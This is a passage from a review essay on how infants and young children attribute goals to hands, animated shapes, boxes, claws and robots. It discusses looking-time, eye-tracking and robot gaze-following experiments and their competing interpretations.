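The mu rhythm's weakening before a reach comes closer to doing this. The infants must have expected the reach from what they had seen on earlier trials, since there was not yet a movement to match. But they might have used their motor systems to understand the reach the first time they saw it, and then remembered it.

The change in the P400 after training suggests that acting affects perception, as the own-experience account requires, but neither this change nor the looking-time results show how.

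In their 2025 critical review, *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions*, Bertenthal and Boyer find that much of the evidence suggests infants match human and non-human actions to their own differently, but they also identify methodological problems and alternative explanations that researchers have not fully addressed. They attribute some of these problems to a habit of studying action understanding mainly through motor development. They recommend studying it as part of a larger system of developing behaviors, in which motor experience is one influence among several. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, who are more sympathetic to the own-experience account, accept in their own 2025 review that many of the broader claims about mirror neurons deserve the scrutiny they have received.

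Recent work on predictive gaze increasingly allows that infants may predict a goal in more than one way. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025), a study of 12-month-olds watching live actions, describes both motor experience and observable cues as possible sources of prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers specify when infants use each source. One useful experiment would measure brain activity and predictive gaze in the same infants while the goal of a reach changes location. De Klerk and colleagues measured looking in one group and brain activity in another, so they could not tell whether the infants with the most motor activity also made the best predictions.

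## Boxes, shapes and claws that behave like agents

If infants can read a goal from the way something behaves, they should be able to do so even when it has no hands, face or skin. Researchers have tested this with circles on a screen, boxes, a paper tube and a fuzzy green oval. Positive results are hard to reconcile with the own-experience account, because no infant has moved as a circle or a box does.

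### A circle that jumps over a barrier

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) devised the jumping-circle experiment to test whether infants could work out what an agent would do in a situation the infants had not seen before. The experiment later became the main evidence for the efficiency principle.

Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, describes the animation. Twelve-month-olds saw a large circle and a small one with a rectangle between them. The large circle swelled and shrank back, and the small one did the same. The small circle then moved towards the large one, stopped at the rectangle, and returned to its starting point. Finally it jumped over the rectangle and continued until the two circles touched. Adults who watched tended to describe the events in terms of what the circles thought or wanted.

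A second group of infants saw the same movements, but the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. The researchers then removed the rectangle for both groups, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The first group looked longer at the jump, which was no longer necessary, while the second group looked about equally at both events.

Novelty cannot explain the first group's preference, because the straight path was the new one. The second group's results make it unlikely that infants just find jumps more interesting.

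These circles showed several signs of being alive, such as starting to move by themselves and seeming to respond to each other. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, asked whether infants need to see anything start moving by itself. The small circle flew over the rectangle in a curve, and infants could not tell whether it was moving under its own power or had been thrown. A comparison group saw a rectangle with room to pass underneath, so the circle did not need to fly over it. According to Wik, nine- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the curved path once the rectangle was gone, but only if it had been in the way. Six-month-olds did not show this pattern.

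*Goal attribution without agency cues* concludes that infants' early reasoning is "principle-based" rather than "cue-based". On this view, infants apply the efficiency principle to anything it fits, without first having to identify an agent.

By 12 months, infants can also use the principle to infer something they have not seen. In a 2003 experiment that Wik describes, a screen hid the place where an obstacle might have been, and the circle jumped. Infants looked longer at the jump if removing the screen revealed no obstacle. In another experiment, they could not see where the action ended, but seemed to infer a likely goal from the movement and the obstacle. Nine-month-olds did not make either inference.

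Some psychologists doubt that any of this involves goals. Skerry and Spelke (2014) note an argument that infants could expect a certain path without representing the action as goal-directed. Liu and Spelke (2017) consider the related possibility that infants start with simpler assumptions, for example that agents face their goals and travel across flat surfaces. An infant who assumed this would find it odd when an agent jumped with no obstacle in its way, whether or not she cared about efficiency.

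In Liu and Spelke's experiment, as Wik describes it, six-month-olds first saw an agent make a high jump for no reason. A small barrier then appeared in its way, and the agent made either the same high jump or a lower one. Infants looked longer at the high jump, although it was familiar and both actions were jumps. When no barrier appeared, they looked equally long at both. Apparently six-month-olds compare a jump with what the obstacle requires, even if they have only seen the agent waste effort before.

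### A box that seems to control itself

Luo and Baillargeon tested five-month-olds with a box, using a setup closer to Woodward's test, in which an agent goes to one of two objects, than to the one where a circle jumps a barrier and has only one place to go. At the time, five months was the youngest age at which anyone had found infants attributing goals to people, so finding that five-month-olds also attribute a goal to a box would count against the view that infants first attribute goals to people.

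Baillargeon and colleagues describe a procedure in which infants first saw a box move back and forth in the middle of a stage. Two objects then appeared, and the box went to one of them and rested against it. After the objects swapped places, infants looked longer when the box went to the other object. They did not look longer if the box had a long handle that stuck out through the side wall, since somebody could then have been pushing it.

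The box moved to the same object in both versions, so if infants had only associated the box with the object, the handle should have made little difference, unless it distracted them. The result also fits infants' failure with Woodward's claw, since they could not see what controlled the claw either.

Infants notice when an object moves without a push, but this alone is not enough to make them see a goal. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants’ Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, found that infants of five to six and a half months were surprised when an apparently inert box reversed direction by itself, but not when a self-propelled box did. Baillargeon and colleagues argue that infants keep this expectation about physical powers separate from agency. They cite an experiment in which eight-month-olds expected an object to have insides,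 and looked longer if it turned out to be hollow, only when it had both moved by itself and behaved like an agent.

### Taking a different route

In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues showed six-and-a-half-month-old infants a person, a humanoid robot or a box going around an obstacle. The infants did not respond to the box as goal-directed. Csibra thought this might be because its route never varied. Baillargeon and colleagues and Wik both describe his 2008 experiment, in which the box went around the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants of the same age looked longer when the box kept making a detour after the obstacle had gone. A box that had always taken the same route did not produce this result.

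This finding limits the conclusion that Csibra and his colleagues had reached in 1999. The box with a fixed route also acted efficiently, so at six and a half months efficiency was not enough without some further sign that the box could pursue a goal. The box with a varying route was not adapting to anything, because the obstacle stayed where it was. Csibra suggests that infants need to see some variation or unpredictability in an unfamiliar object's behavior before they attribute a goal to it. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest instead that the box seemed to choose its route each time. Both accounts fit the result, but the second better explains why infants at six and 12 months also attribute a goal to an unfamiliar thing that merely turns towards an object before approaching it.

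### Objects that respond to people

Shimizu and Johnson (2004) gave some 12-month-olds a reason to see an object as an agent before it approached a toy. According to Baillargeon and colleagues, the infants watched an oval object covered in green fibre go to one of two toys and rest there. Those who saw only this later looked equally long whether it went to the same toy or the other one. Those who had first seen it hold a "conversation" with an experimenter, who spoke in English while it replied with varying beeps, looked longer when it went to the other toy.

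Two further conditions show that infants were responding to the exchange. They did not treat the oval as an agent when only the experimenter talked or only the oval beeped. In a related experiment, infants of 14 to 15 months looked in the direction the oval had turned, but only if it had taken part in a conversation.

Beier and Carey (2013) found that whether infants treat an object as an agent after it takes turns with a person depends on the context of the exchange. In one experiment, which Baillargeon and colleagues describe, a brown object beeped in reply to an experimenter. Infants of 12 to 13 months treated it as an agent if he had clapped his hands at it playfully, but not if he had knocked two sticks together with a neutral expression. Beier and Carey add that infants may use a different process when an object responds directly to them. Earlier work suggested that only the link between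 the infant's behavior and the object's reaction matters in that case.

Shimizu and Johnson's experiment is some of the best evidence for the agent-detection account. The conversation changed how infants interpreted the approach that followed, even though it did not show that the approach was efficient and had no effect on the toy. But the experiment provides little evidence about where the ability to detect agents comes from. By their first birthday, infants have seen many conversations and could have learned that things which reply to people usually have goals.

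### How the cues combine at different ages

Biro and Leslie (2007) compared cues within one experiment, summarised in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* (Elsner and Adam, 2021). Infants of six, nine and 12 months saw either a human hand or a paper tube repeatedly poke one of two objects. The objects then changed places, as in Woodward's test. The researchers varied whether the agent approached from different angles, whether it moved by itself, and whether it lifted the object. The table shows when infants looked longer at a poke to the new object.

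| Agent and cues | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that approaches from different angles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tube that approaches from different angles | No | No | No |
| Tube that moves by itself and lifts the object | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tube with all three cues | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Infants do not start poking things until about nine months, so the six-month-olds succeeded with a hand action they could not yet do. This counts against the idea that infants need experience of the particular movement. However, at every age, infants needed less support from cues with the hand than with the tube, so something about hands had already given them part of the information they needed.

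Biro and Leslie propose that infants learn which things usually show these cues. Hands start moving by themselves, change course and affect what they touch, so an infant who has seen this often enough doesn't need to see it again. Elsner and Adam describe a later experiment that fits this idea. After twelve-month-olds had watched and performed a back-of-hand touch that lifted a toy, they encoded the goal of the same touch even when it lifted nothing. Nine-month-olds did not benefit from the same experience. Because the training included both acting and watching, the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

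Six-month-olds do not always need three cues. Infants of about that age attributed a goal to Csibra's box even though it did not affect anything it reached, and five-month-olds attributed one to Luo and Baillargeon's box. The tube may have been harder to interpret because its poke was strange, or because a tube that enters a scene looks like something a person is holding. How convincing a display's cues are probably matters at least as much as their number.

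Infants can also attribute a goal to something that did not start moving by itself. In a 2007 study by Biro, Csibra and Gergely that Wik describes, a third ball hit the small one and set it moving. Twelve-month-olds still attributed a goal to the small ball, but were less likely to do so if there was a delay between the impact and the movement. Biro and colleagues conclude that agency cues make infants more likely to see a goal but are not necessary. This compromise between the teleological and agent-detection accounts fits the results at 12 months better than either account alone.

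### Looking ahead to where a claw will go

With enough cues, infants can also predict where a claw will go. In eye-tracking experiments from Elsner and Adam's laboratory, 11-month-olds looked at a toy before a human hand reached it, but they followed a mechanical claw with their eyes instead of looking ahead. When the claw started moving by itself, varied its approach and had a visible effect on the toy, they looked at the toy before the claw reached it too.

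The next experiment separated these cues. Infants looked ahead when the claw lifted the toy, even though it moved mechanically, but not when it moved by itself and varied its approach without affecting the toy. So the effect on the toy seems to have mattered most for predictive gaze. Unpublished data from the same laboratory suggest that an effect can also help infants look ahead when they watch a hand. Six-month-olds only followed a grasping hand with their eyes, seven-month-olds looked ahead if the grasp had an effect, and 11-month-olds looked ahead whether or not it did.

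There is a simpler explanation for the claw result. Infants began to look ahead after the first few trials, by which time they had seen the toy rise. They could have looked at the toy early because they expected it to do something interesting, without seeing it as the claw's goal. Elsner and Adam acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether infants predict goals or only the end points of movements.

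They also call the evidence on non-human agents sparse and mixed. In Falck-Ytter's 2006 experiment, neither 6- nor 12-month-olds looked ahead when a ball with a face, arms and legs moved by itself to a bucket, even though its arrival set off a sound and a moving smiley face. A striking effect is therefore not always enough to make infants look ahead. In a later study by Biro, 13-month-olds did look ahead when a ball jumped over obstacles of different heights to reach another ball.

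### Why a second object often matters

In Luo and Baillargeon's study, infants who had seen the box approach a lone object formed no clear expectation once a second object appeared. Researchers have found the same with human and non-human agents, in infants aged about three and a half to 12 and a half months. This result seems odd because repeatedly approaching something is an obvious sign of wanting to get to it.

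The agent-detection account's explanation is that infants don't know what the box prefers, which assumes that they have attributed a goal to it. Hernik and Southgate proposed in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* that infants had not attributed a goal, because a straight approach to a lone object shows neither a choice nor a sensible response to an obstacle. If they are right, adding another sign of a goal should be enough for infants to form an expectation.

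Forty-eight nine-month-olds watched four short videos in which an animated red block moved to a single target. For one group, a wall blocked the direct route, and the wall's width and the size of the block's detour varied. A second group saw the same detours with no wall, and a third saw the detours with a wall too short to explain them. In the test, the familiar target was on the opposite side and a new target stood where it had been.

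| What infants saw before the test (16 in each group) | New object (seconds) | Familiar object in its new place (seconds) | Infants who looked longer at new-object trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour around a wall in the way | 10.76 | 7.38 | 12 |
| Same detour, no wall | 5.10 | 5.99 | 7 |
| Same detour, wall too short to need it | 7.55 | 9.72 | 8 |

Only the first group looked reliably longer at the new-object trial (p = .029), an effect of roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, estimated from the reported statistics. The third group matters because infants might have taken the wall for an object the block was rejecting, which would have shown a choice. Infants in the third group could have read the short wall the same way, but they did not look reliably longer at the new-object trial. The differences between the first group and each of the others were only just reliable (p = .038 and p = .048),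 so the finding needs replication.

Baillargeon and colleagues count adjusting to an obstacle as a sign of agency, which could explain why the second and third groups failed, but not how the first group knew what the block would prefer. Hernik and Southgate mention that the preference view could still hold if infants always attribute a goal and extra cues make it more specific, changing it from "an object" to "this object". Their experiment cannot rule this out.

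As with a straight reach, infants could not tell from efficiency whether the goal was the object or its location. They must have decided this some other way, perhaps by assuming that goals are usually objects.

Infants can use a choice they have seen to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. Baillargeon and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent repeatedly chose one object over another, and a third object then replaced the rejected one. Infants still expected the agent to choose its original object, but they had no such expectation if that object had been alone at first.

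The single-object results also show that novelty alone cannot explain the difference between the two versions of Woodward's test. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* reports that nine-month-olds looked more at an agent's usual target than at the other object during familiarization. The other object was therefore relatively new to them, which might explain why they looked longer when the agent went to it. But in the single-object version, the second object is completely new, and infants usually don't look longer when the agent goes to it.

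### Impossible arms and animated shapes

In *Infants attribute goals even to biologically impossible actions*, Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested the role of experience differently, by keeping the human hand but changing how it moved. Infants of six to eight months saw an arm bend around obstacles in a way no real arm could, and they treated the action as goal-directed as long as it was physically efficient. Baillargeon and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that infants expect agents to use fewer actions, as well as shorter paths, to get an object.

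No infant has made such a movement or seen anyone make it, so this result is very hard to explain by motor simulation. It is easier to explain with Gerson and Woodward's version of the own-experience account, because the arm still ended in a hand. But as with the reaches over a barrier, that account needs the efficiency principle to explain why the route mattered.

Animated shapes avoid this complication because they have no hands. In 2021, Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues published the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark*, a set of animations in which simple shapes move around a small world seen from above. It was designed to give infants and machine-learning models the same tests. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić and colleagues reported that 11-month-olds expected the shapes to go to particular objects rather than particular places, and to move efficiently.

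The neural networks in that study did not match the infants' expectations, so watching such animations is not enough to produce those expectations, at least in those networks. This is only weak evidence against associative accounts of infants, who already have 11 months of experience with people, animals and objects. The infant findings are more informative because they show that infants attribute object goals and expect efficient action in the same kind of display, with agents that have hardly any human features. However, 11-month-olds have also had half a year of practice at reaching.

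### How large the efficiency effect is

Wik's student thesis is a meta-analysis of experiments in which a barrier disappears or changes. It combines results for human and non-human agents from 15 papers. In 36 experimental conditions with 737 infants, infants looked longer at the inefficient action, with an average standardised effect of 0.43. In 17 control conditions with 283 infants, where the agent had made a needless detour from the start, the average effect was −0.07, which was not reliably different from zero. The thesis has not been through a journal's peer review, and its supervisor, Hernik, has worked on this question himself.

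| Age | Average effect in experimental conditions | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 0.19 | .158 |
| 6 to 7 months | 0.57 | .042 |
| 8 to 10 months | 0.32 | < .001 |
| 12 to 14 months | 0.83 | < .001 |

The result for the control conditions is useful because most of the individual control groups were too small to show that infants had no preference. Infants often prefer new things, so they might have preferred the new, straight path. Pooling the groups should have revealed that preference, but it did not. Wik suggests that infants notice the agent's inefficiency and stop trying to predict what it will do. Jumps may also be more eventful than straight paths, which could have cancelled out the appeal of novelty. If so, the difference between experimental and control conditions would still be evidence that the barrier mattered.

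The average of 0.43 is probably too high. Statistical tests suggested that small studies with weak results were missing, and the largest effect came from a group of only 14 infants. Kunin and colleagues found an average of 0.29 across a wider range of experiments on infants' expectations, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. Results also varied far more between Wik's experimental conditions than chance would explain, so an average across hands, people and circles does not show how strongly infants respond to any one of them.

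### Whether infants are extending what they know about hands

The own-experience account is compatible with nearly all of these findings if, as Gerson and Woodward propose, infants extend what they know about their own reaching to agents that look different. Elsner and Adam offer a similar mechanism but give a role to watching as well as acting. When a claw shows agency cues, infants may use what they already know about human reaching to predict where it will go.

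If this reply is right, we would expect Biro and Leslie's finding that infants needed fewer cues for a hand than for a tube. We would also expect infants to fail with circles at six months and succeed at nine, as they did. Much of the evidence comes from infants of nine months or older, who have been picking things up for long enough to have made the comparison. Their responses, including those of 12-month-olds to a beeping green oval, cannot settle what three-month-olds need to read a goal.

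The younger infants are harder to account for. If understanding spreads from hands to other objects, infants should succeed with hands before they succeed with boxes. But infants succeeded with Luo and Baillargeon's box at five months, the same age as they had with people. Untrained three-month-olds succeeded with Luo's box, although infants of that age usually fail with a hand. These three-month-olds had no understanding of grasping to extend to the box, unless they had gained it from three months of swiping at toys.

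One could reply that infants understand the box by extending their experience of some movement other than grasping. A three-month-old can turn her head and eyes towards a toy, which is a little like a box moving towards a toy. But if any of an infant's movements can be the starting point, the account no longer predicts when she should understand a reach, and that prediction connected it to the development of reaching.

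The evidence at three months is thin, however, because it rests on one small study, and Liu and Almeida left many of its infants out of their main analysis. The efficiency studies do not add to it, because the three-month-olds Wik describes were watching human reaches. Even younger infants do seem to notice some of the cues. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies a few days old turn towards simple shapes that move by themselves or change speed, and Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, cite similar findings. But a newborn could prefer to look at such a shape without expecting it to go anywhere in particular.

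Luo's experiment therefore needs a larger replication, preferably with a hand and a box in the same study. Ideally, researchers would also train some of the infants with sticky mittens first. If infants extend what they learn from their own hands to other objects, training should eventually help them with a box that shows only weak signs of agency. If they identify agents independently of their own actions, training should help them only with the hand.

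## Infants and robots

A humanoid robot can behave like an agent, as a box can, but it also has a head, eyes and arms. Researchers can program it to move in exactly the same way for every infant. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies that used robots with children under three. Ten of these dealt with how children understand a robot's actions, and all ten used humanoid robots.

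Researchers have measured several of infants' responses to robots, and these don't all show the same thing. An infant can encode a robot's goal, follow its gaze by looking where its head has turned, and learn from it socially. Social learning can mean copying what the robot does or learning more about an object because the robot looked at it.

Some theories hold that infants learn to follow gaze through simple social reinforcement, without needing to understand other people's mental states (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021, *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*). Nagai and colleagues taught a robot to follow gaze this way. So an infant who looks where a robot looks may not understand that the robot sees or wants anything.

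### A robot's path and a robot's reach

In Kamewari and colleagues' 2005 experiment, six-and-a-half-month-olds attributed a goal to a humanoid robot but not to a box going around an obstacle. The robot, Robovie, has a movable head, eyes with pupils, arms and a wheeled base. According to Flatebø and colleagues, infants also took account of whether the robot's path was the most efficient one.

In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) reports that young infants can attribute a goal to a box. He notes that Kamewari's result had seemed to show that they find goals only in people and human-like creatures. Kamewari's infants may have taken the robot's human shape as a sign that it could pursue goals, whereas Csibra's infants had to see the box vary its route before they attributed a goal to it.

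Motor simulation does not easily explain the result with the robot, because infants of this age can't walk around obstacles and the robot rolled instead of walking. However, infants have often watched people walk around things, and could have extended what they knew about people to something with a similar outline. The experiment does not show whether the head, the eyes, the arms or the whole figure mattered.

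In *Infants' Prediction of Humanoid Robot's Goal-Directed Action*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 17-month-olds as they watched videos of a reach. Sixteen infants saw a woman, and 14 saw a later version of the robot Robovie. In each six-second video, the agent looked at the camera, looked at its right hand while raising it slightly, and then reached for one of two toys. The researchers expected infants to predict the woman's reach sooner than the robot's, but in both groups infants looked at the toy an average of 0.73 seconds before the hand got there.

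This is only modest evidence that infants predict the two equally well. The researchers calculated that the data were about 3.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a difference of about half a second in either direction, but that estimate is uncertain because the standard deviations don't match the paper's test statistics.

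The infants also had no consistent goal to remember, because the agent took each toy once from each side across the four videos that each infant saw. They had to work out its target while the arm was moving. The experiment therefore shows that infants can predict where a robot's movement will end, but not that they would expect the robot to reach for the same toy after the toys swapped places. The agent's head turned towards the toy at the same time as its hand moved, so its gaze did not reveal the target early, but an infant could still have followed the head instead of the hand.

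Manzi and colleagues suggest that infants matched the robot's reach to their own, and that its human features made up for its unfamiliarity. They contrast their result with research in which infants did not predict a mechanical arm's grasp until 18 months. But their study did not include a mechanical arm. In other experiments, 11-month-olds looked ahead to a claw's target when the claw lifted the toy, so infants can evidently predict some machines' actions without a human figure.

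### Following a robot's gaze

In *The power of human gaze on infant learning* (2013), Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues showed 12-month-olds videos in which a person or a robot looked at an object. According to *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on gaze and infants' language, infants followed the gaze of both, but only the person's gaze improved how they processed the object. In a related experiment, 12-month-olds expected to find an object where a person had looked, but not where a robot had. Ten-month-olds did not reliably expect an object in either case.

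So a one-year-old may turn to look where a robot is looking without expecting to find anything there. Speech seems to help. Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues report in *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?* that when the robot also spoke, 12-month-olds preferred to look at the object it had looked at and processed that object better. Non-speech sounds did not have these effects. The robot appeared only on video, so it could not respond to the infants. Apparently a robot doesn't have to be responsive to help infants learn, as long as it behaves like a person in some other way.

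In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) found that infants of this age also responded differently to human and robot gaze. Thirty-two infants watched a person or the robot Robovie turn towards a toy or away from it before acting on the toy. When the person had looked at the toy, infants looked at it about 0.4 seconds sooner than when the person had looked away. The direction of the robot's gaze made no reliable difference.

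In the two studies by Manzi's team, which used similar robots, seventeen-month-olds predicted a robot's reach when its head and hand moved together, but their predictions did not improve when the robot looked at the toy first. This suggests that infants can use a robot's movement to predict its target before they treat its gaze as informative. However, the studies showed different videos to different infants, so this needs testing within a single experiment.

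Younger infants also respond to a robot that looks at them. PsyPost's *Robot's eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* describes an experiment in which 114 infants aged six to eight months met a person, a humanoid robot called Nao or a vase. The person and the robot either looked at the infant or away. The infants responded similarly to eye contact from the robot and from the person, but this is not evidence that they would expect to find an object where the robot looks.

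### A robot that plays with an adult

Arita and colleagues (2005) studied whether ten-month-olds expect people to talk to a robot. Infants first saw an actor with a robot that interacted with the actor, stood still, or moved like a person without interacting. Another adult then spoke to either the actor or the robot. Infants who had seen the robot interact looked equally long at both events, while the others looked longer when the adult spoke to the robot. Arita and colleagues conclude that infants attribute a mind to a robot only if it interacts with people, in a passage reprinted in Broadview Press' *Exercises Chapter 13* (2014).

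That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that infants responded differently when somebody talked to the robot, depending on what they had seen it do. They could have learned that this machine is something people talk to, without thinking that it has a mind or wants anything.

In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) tested whether watching such an interaction also affects gaze following. They randomly assigned 64 infants aged 18 months to four groups. The robot was a metallic humanoid 50 centimetres tall, with two black-rimmed cameras that looked like eyes. In the social group, infants watched an adult ask the robot questions such as "Where is your tummy?", which it answered by touching its torso. The robot also copied her arm movements, and she then copied two of its movements. An operator in the next room triggered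 each movement the robot made.

For two of the other groups, the computer replayed the same robot movements. In one, the adult sat still, and in the other she performed her actions in reverse order, so they no longer matched the robot's. In the last group, the adult acted as before but the robot did nothing. The adult then left the room, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two toys on either side of the infant. Infants scored a point for each trial in which they looked first at the toy the robot turned towards, and lost a point for each trial in which they looked first at the other toy.

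| What infants saw before the test | Infants who followed the robot's gaze at least once | Average score (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and robot interact | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moves, adult sits still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Adult and robot move, but don't match | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Adult acts, robot stays still | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

The proportion of infants who followed the robot's gaze differed reliably across the four groups (p = .005), and only the social group had an average score reliably above zero. Meltzoff and colleagues required infants to look at the toy itself, more than a metre away. This was stricter than the test with the beeping green oval, in which researchers counted any look to the correct side.

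The researchers infer that infants who had seen the robot interact took it to be something that can see. But they did not compare the social group with each of the other groups separately. Applying Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, to the published counts gives p ≈ .001 for the comparison with the motionless robot, about .07 for the robot whose adult partner sat still, and about .25 for the mismatched pair. The clearest difference is therefore between a robot that had interacted and one that had never moved.

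The infants who had seen a motionless robot also did not see it move its arms during the test. In the other groups, the robot raised and lowered its arms before two of the four trials to attract attention. Infants may therefore have followed the motionless robot's gaze less because it had seemed inert, not because it had ignored the adult. The experiment suggests that interaction helps, but a larger one is needed to show that it helps more than movement alone.

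### Copying a robot

Completing an action that somebody else failed to finish is better evidence that a child inferred a goal than copying a successful action, which she can do by reproducing what she saw. Itakura (2008), in *Development of Mentalizing and Communication*, describes an experiment by Meltzoff in which adults tried to pull a dumbbell apart, but their hands slipped off. Eighteen-month-olds pulled the dumbbell apart themselves after watching the adults fail, but not after watching a mechanical device fail.

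Itakura and colleagues used Robovie in place of the adult. Children aged 24 to 35 months watched videos in which the robot tried to pull a dumbbell apart, put beads in a cup or hang an elastic band on a peg. It succeeded in some videos and failed in others, for example by dropping the beads outside the cup. In two of the four video conditions it made eye contact with an adult before and after the action, but in the other two it did not, although the adult behaved the same way. A fifth group of children got the objects without seeing any video.

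Children copied the successful actions whether or not the robot had made eye contact. Flatebø and colleagues report that when the robot failed to put the beads in the cup, children recognised what it was trying to do only if it had made eye contact. The robot had eyes in every video, so eyes alone were not enough for children to recognise the attempt. According to an article from Ritsumeikan University, the adult also treated the robot as a partner, for example by handing it the dumbbell.

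Eye contact could have made children pay more attention to the video in general. If so, it should also have helped them copy the successful actions, unless these were so easy that there was little room for improvement. Alternatively, the robot's looks to the adult may have helped children see that it had failed, much as a child might look up at a parent after dropping something. In that case, the looks would have helped children interpret the action, but children might still think of a robot as having goals without seeing it make eye contact.

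Infants can also copy a nonhuman object in this way. Itakura describes a study by Johnson and colleagues in which 15-month-olds completed the unfinished actions of an object that looked somewhat like an orangutan. The object seemed to move by itself and responded to the infants, but it also had eyes and a nose, so the study doesn't show that responsive behavior is enough without a face.

Infants can copy a robot without understanding what it is trying to do. In the studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed, six- to eight-month-olds copied a robot's body movements. One- to three-year-olds copied its actions with objects, though they copied people more often. Toddlers who had interacted more with the robot beforehand were more likely to copy it, but they may have been more sociable or less fearful to begin with.

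### Human shape, responsive behavior and efficient movement

Infants do not seem to respond to robots just because they mistake them for people. In *Infant discrimination of humanoid robots*, infants aged 6 to 14 months looked longer at a mechanical-looking robot than at a person or a very lifelike android. They looked about equally long at the person and the android, which suggests they couldn't tell the two apart.

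Human shape alone does not explain how infants respond to robots, either. Arita's, Meltzoff's and Itakura's teams each kept the robot's appearance the same and found that infants responded differently depending on what it did. But none of them tested a robot of another shape, so human features may still have made the robot's behavior easier for infants to interpret. The agent-detection account would predict that effect if infants have learned that things with faces and arms are usually agents.

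Flatebø and colleagues describe a study in which nine- and 12-month-olds became more upset when a toy robot moved by itself, perhaps because they had taken it for an inanimate object. This fits the evidence from boxes that infants do not treat something as an agent just because it moves without a push.

The experiments do not show that infants need human shape and efficient movement to see a robot's goal, but responsive behavior to follow its gaze or learn from it. Kamewari's team compared different shapes but not different degrees of responsiveness, while Meltzoff's team varied responsiveness but not shape. Manzi's robot looked straight at the camera before it reached, so even the study of reaching included a social signal.

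### Robots without a human form

Of the 29 studies in the 2024 review, 24 used humanoid robots, four used animal-like ones and one used a ball with a face drawn on it. The reviewers included only robots with eyes, so their results cannot show how infants respond to a factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner. Researchers used the non-humanoid robots to study other questions, such as whether toddlers treat a robot dog as alive.

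There is also little replication. Three of the reviewed studies, which date from before June 2023, examined goal-directed actions, and each addressed a different question. Kamewari's study was about paths and Manzi's was about reaching. The third tested whether 13-month-olds expect a person and a robot to cooperate, and found that they don't.

A better test would use the object-switch procedure with a humanoid, a bare robotic arm and a plain box on wheels, all approaching the same toy along the same path. Some infants would first see the machine respond to an adult, and others would see the same movements replayed at the wrong times. If human shape is necessary, infants should prefer new-object trials only with the humanoid. If they need to see responsive behavior, they should prefer those trials with all three machines, but only after seeing the machine respond to the adult. Adding an obstacle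 for some infants would show whether an efficient detour can replace human shape or responsiveness as a cue.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of human shape from that of familiarity, since infants see people every day but may never have seen a robot. Several of the reviewed studies call for research on whether experience with robots changes how infants respond to them. Families could keep one of the non-humanoid robots at home for a few weeks before the test. If their infants then responded to it as other infants respond to a humanoid, the humanoid's advantage would probably be due to its resemblance to something familiar rather than to the human form itself.

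## Young children, robots and voice assistants

Children can answer questions from about the age of three, so researchers can ask them what they think a machine is doing and why. Most of the infant evidence shows only goal encoding, but a child who says that a robot could have done something else seems to credit it with more than goal encoding requires. Such answers are evidence about goal attribution if the child means them literally.

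### What an answer can mean

Most researchers show a child a device and ask yes/no questions, such as whether it can think or feel. Young children tend to say yes whatever they believe. Some researchers therefore offer two alternatives, such as whether a robot "had to" do something or "could choose" to do otherwise. Others record children talking to a device, or ask them to draw it.

A child's honest answer can still mislead researchers. A four-year-old who says that a vacuum cleaner "wants to" go under the bed may mean only that it is heading that way, just as adults say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that it has desires. Researchers say that people "anthropomorphize" a machine when they attribute human qualities to it, but Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, ask what the word means when children use voice assistants.

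Children may also be pretending. Severson and Carlson (2010) describe Harris's proposal that children at play simulate the point of view of the character they are portraying. A child could imagine a robot's feelings in the same way, and experimenters sometimes encourage this by giving the robot a name and calling it "he".

One way to check whether children mean their answers literally is to tell them what makes the robot move. If the answers are only a manner of speaking, children should have little reason to change them, just as a driver can still say her car doesn't want to start after a mechanic has explained the fault.

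### A robot with a remote control

Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, tested 34 four-year-olds and 32 five-year-olds. Each child watched a robot called Sparky roll up to one ball and hit it, then do the same with another. Sparky was a silver box with wheels, a head and eyes. For half of the children, Sparky seemed to act alone. The rest saw an experimenter press a red button before Sparky hit the red ball and a green button before it hit the green one. In both groups, a second experimenter secretly steered the robot from the next room, so the buttons did nothing.

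A puppet then asked whether Sparky could see, think, remember the child and count to five. Children who had seen no buttons answered yes to 59 percent of these questions, while those who had seen them answered yes to 40 percent (p = .02). The difference was clearest for seeing and remembering. Children said yes to 90 percent of the same questions about a person and 11 percent about a television, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

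The buttons worked rather like the handle on Luo and Baillargeon's box, which stopped infants from treating the box as an agent. But preschoolers had to reason about control at a distance, and some may not have managed it. When asked whether Sparky had moved by himself or something else had made him move, 28 of the 32 five-year-olds answered correctly, but only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds did.

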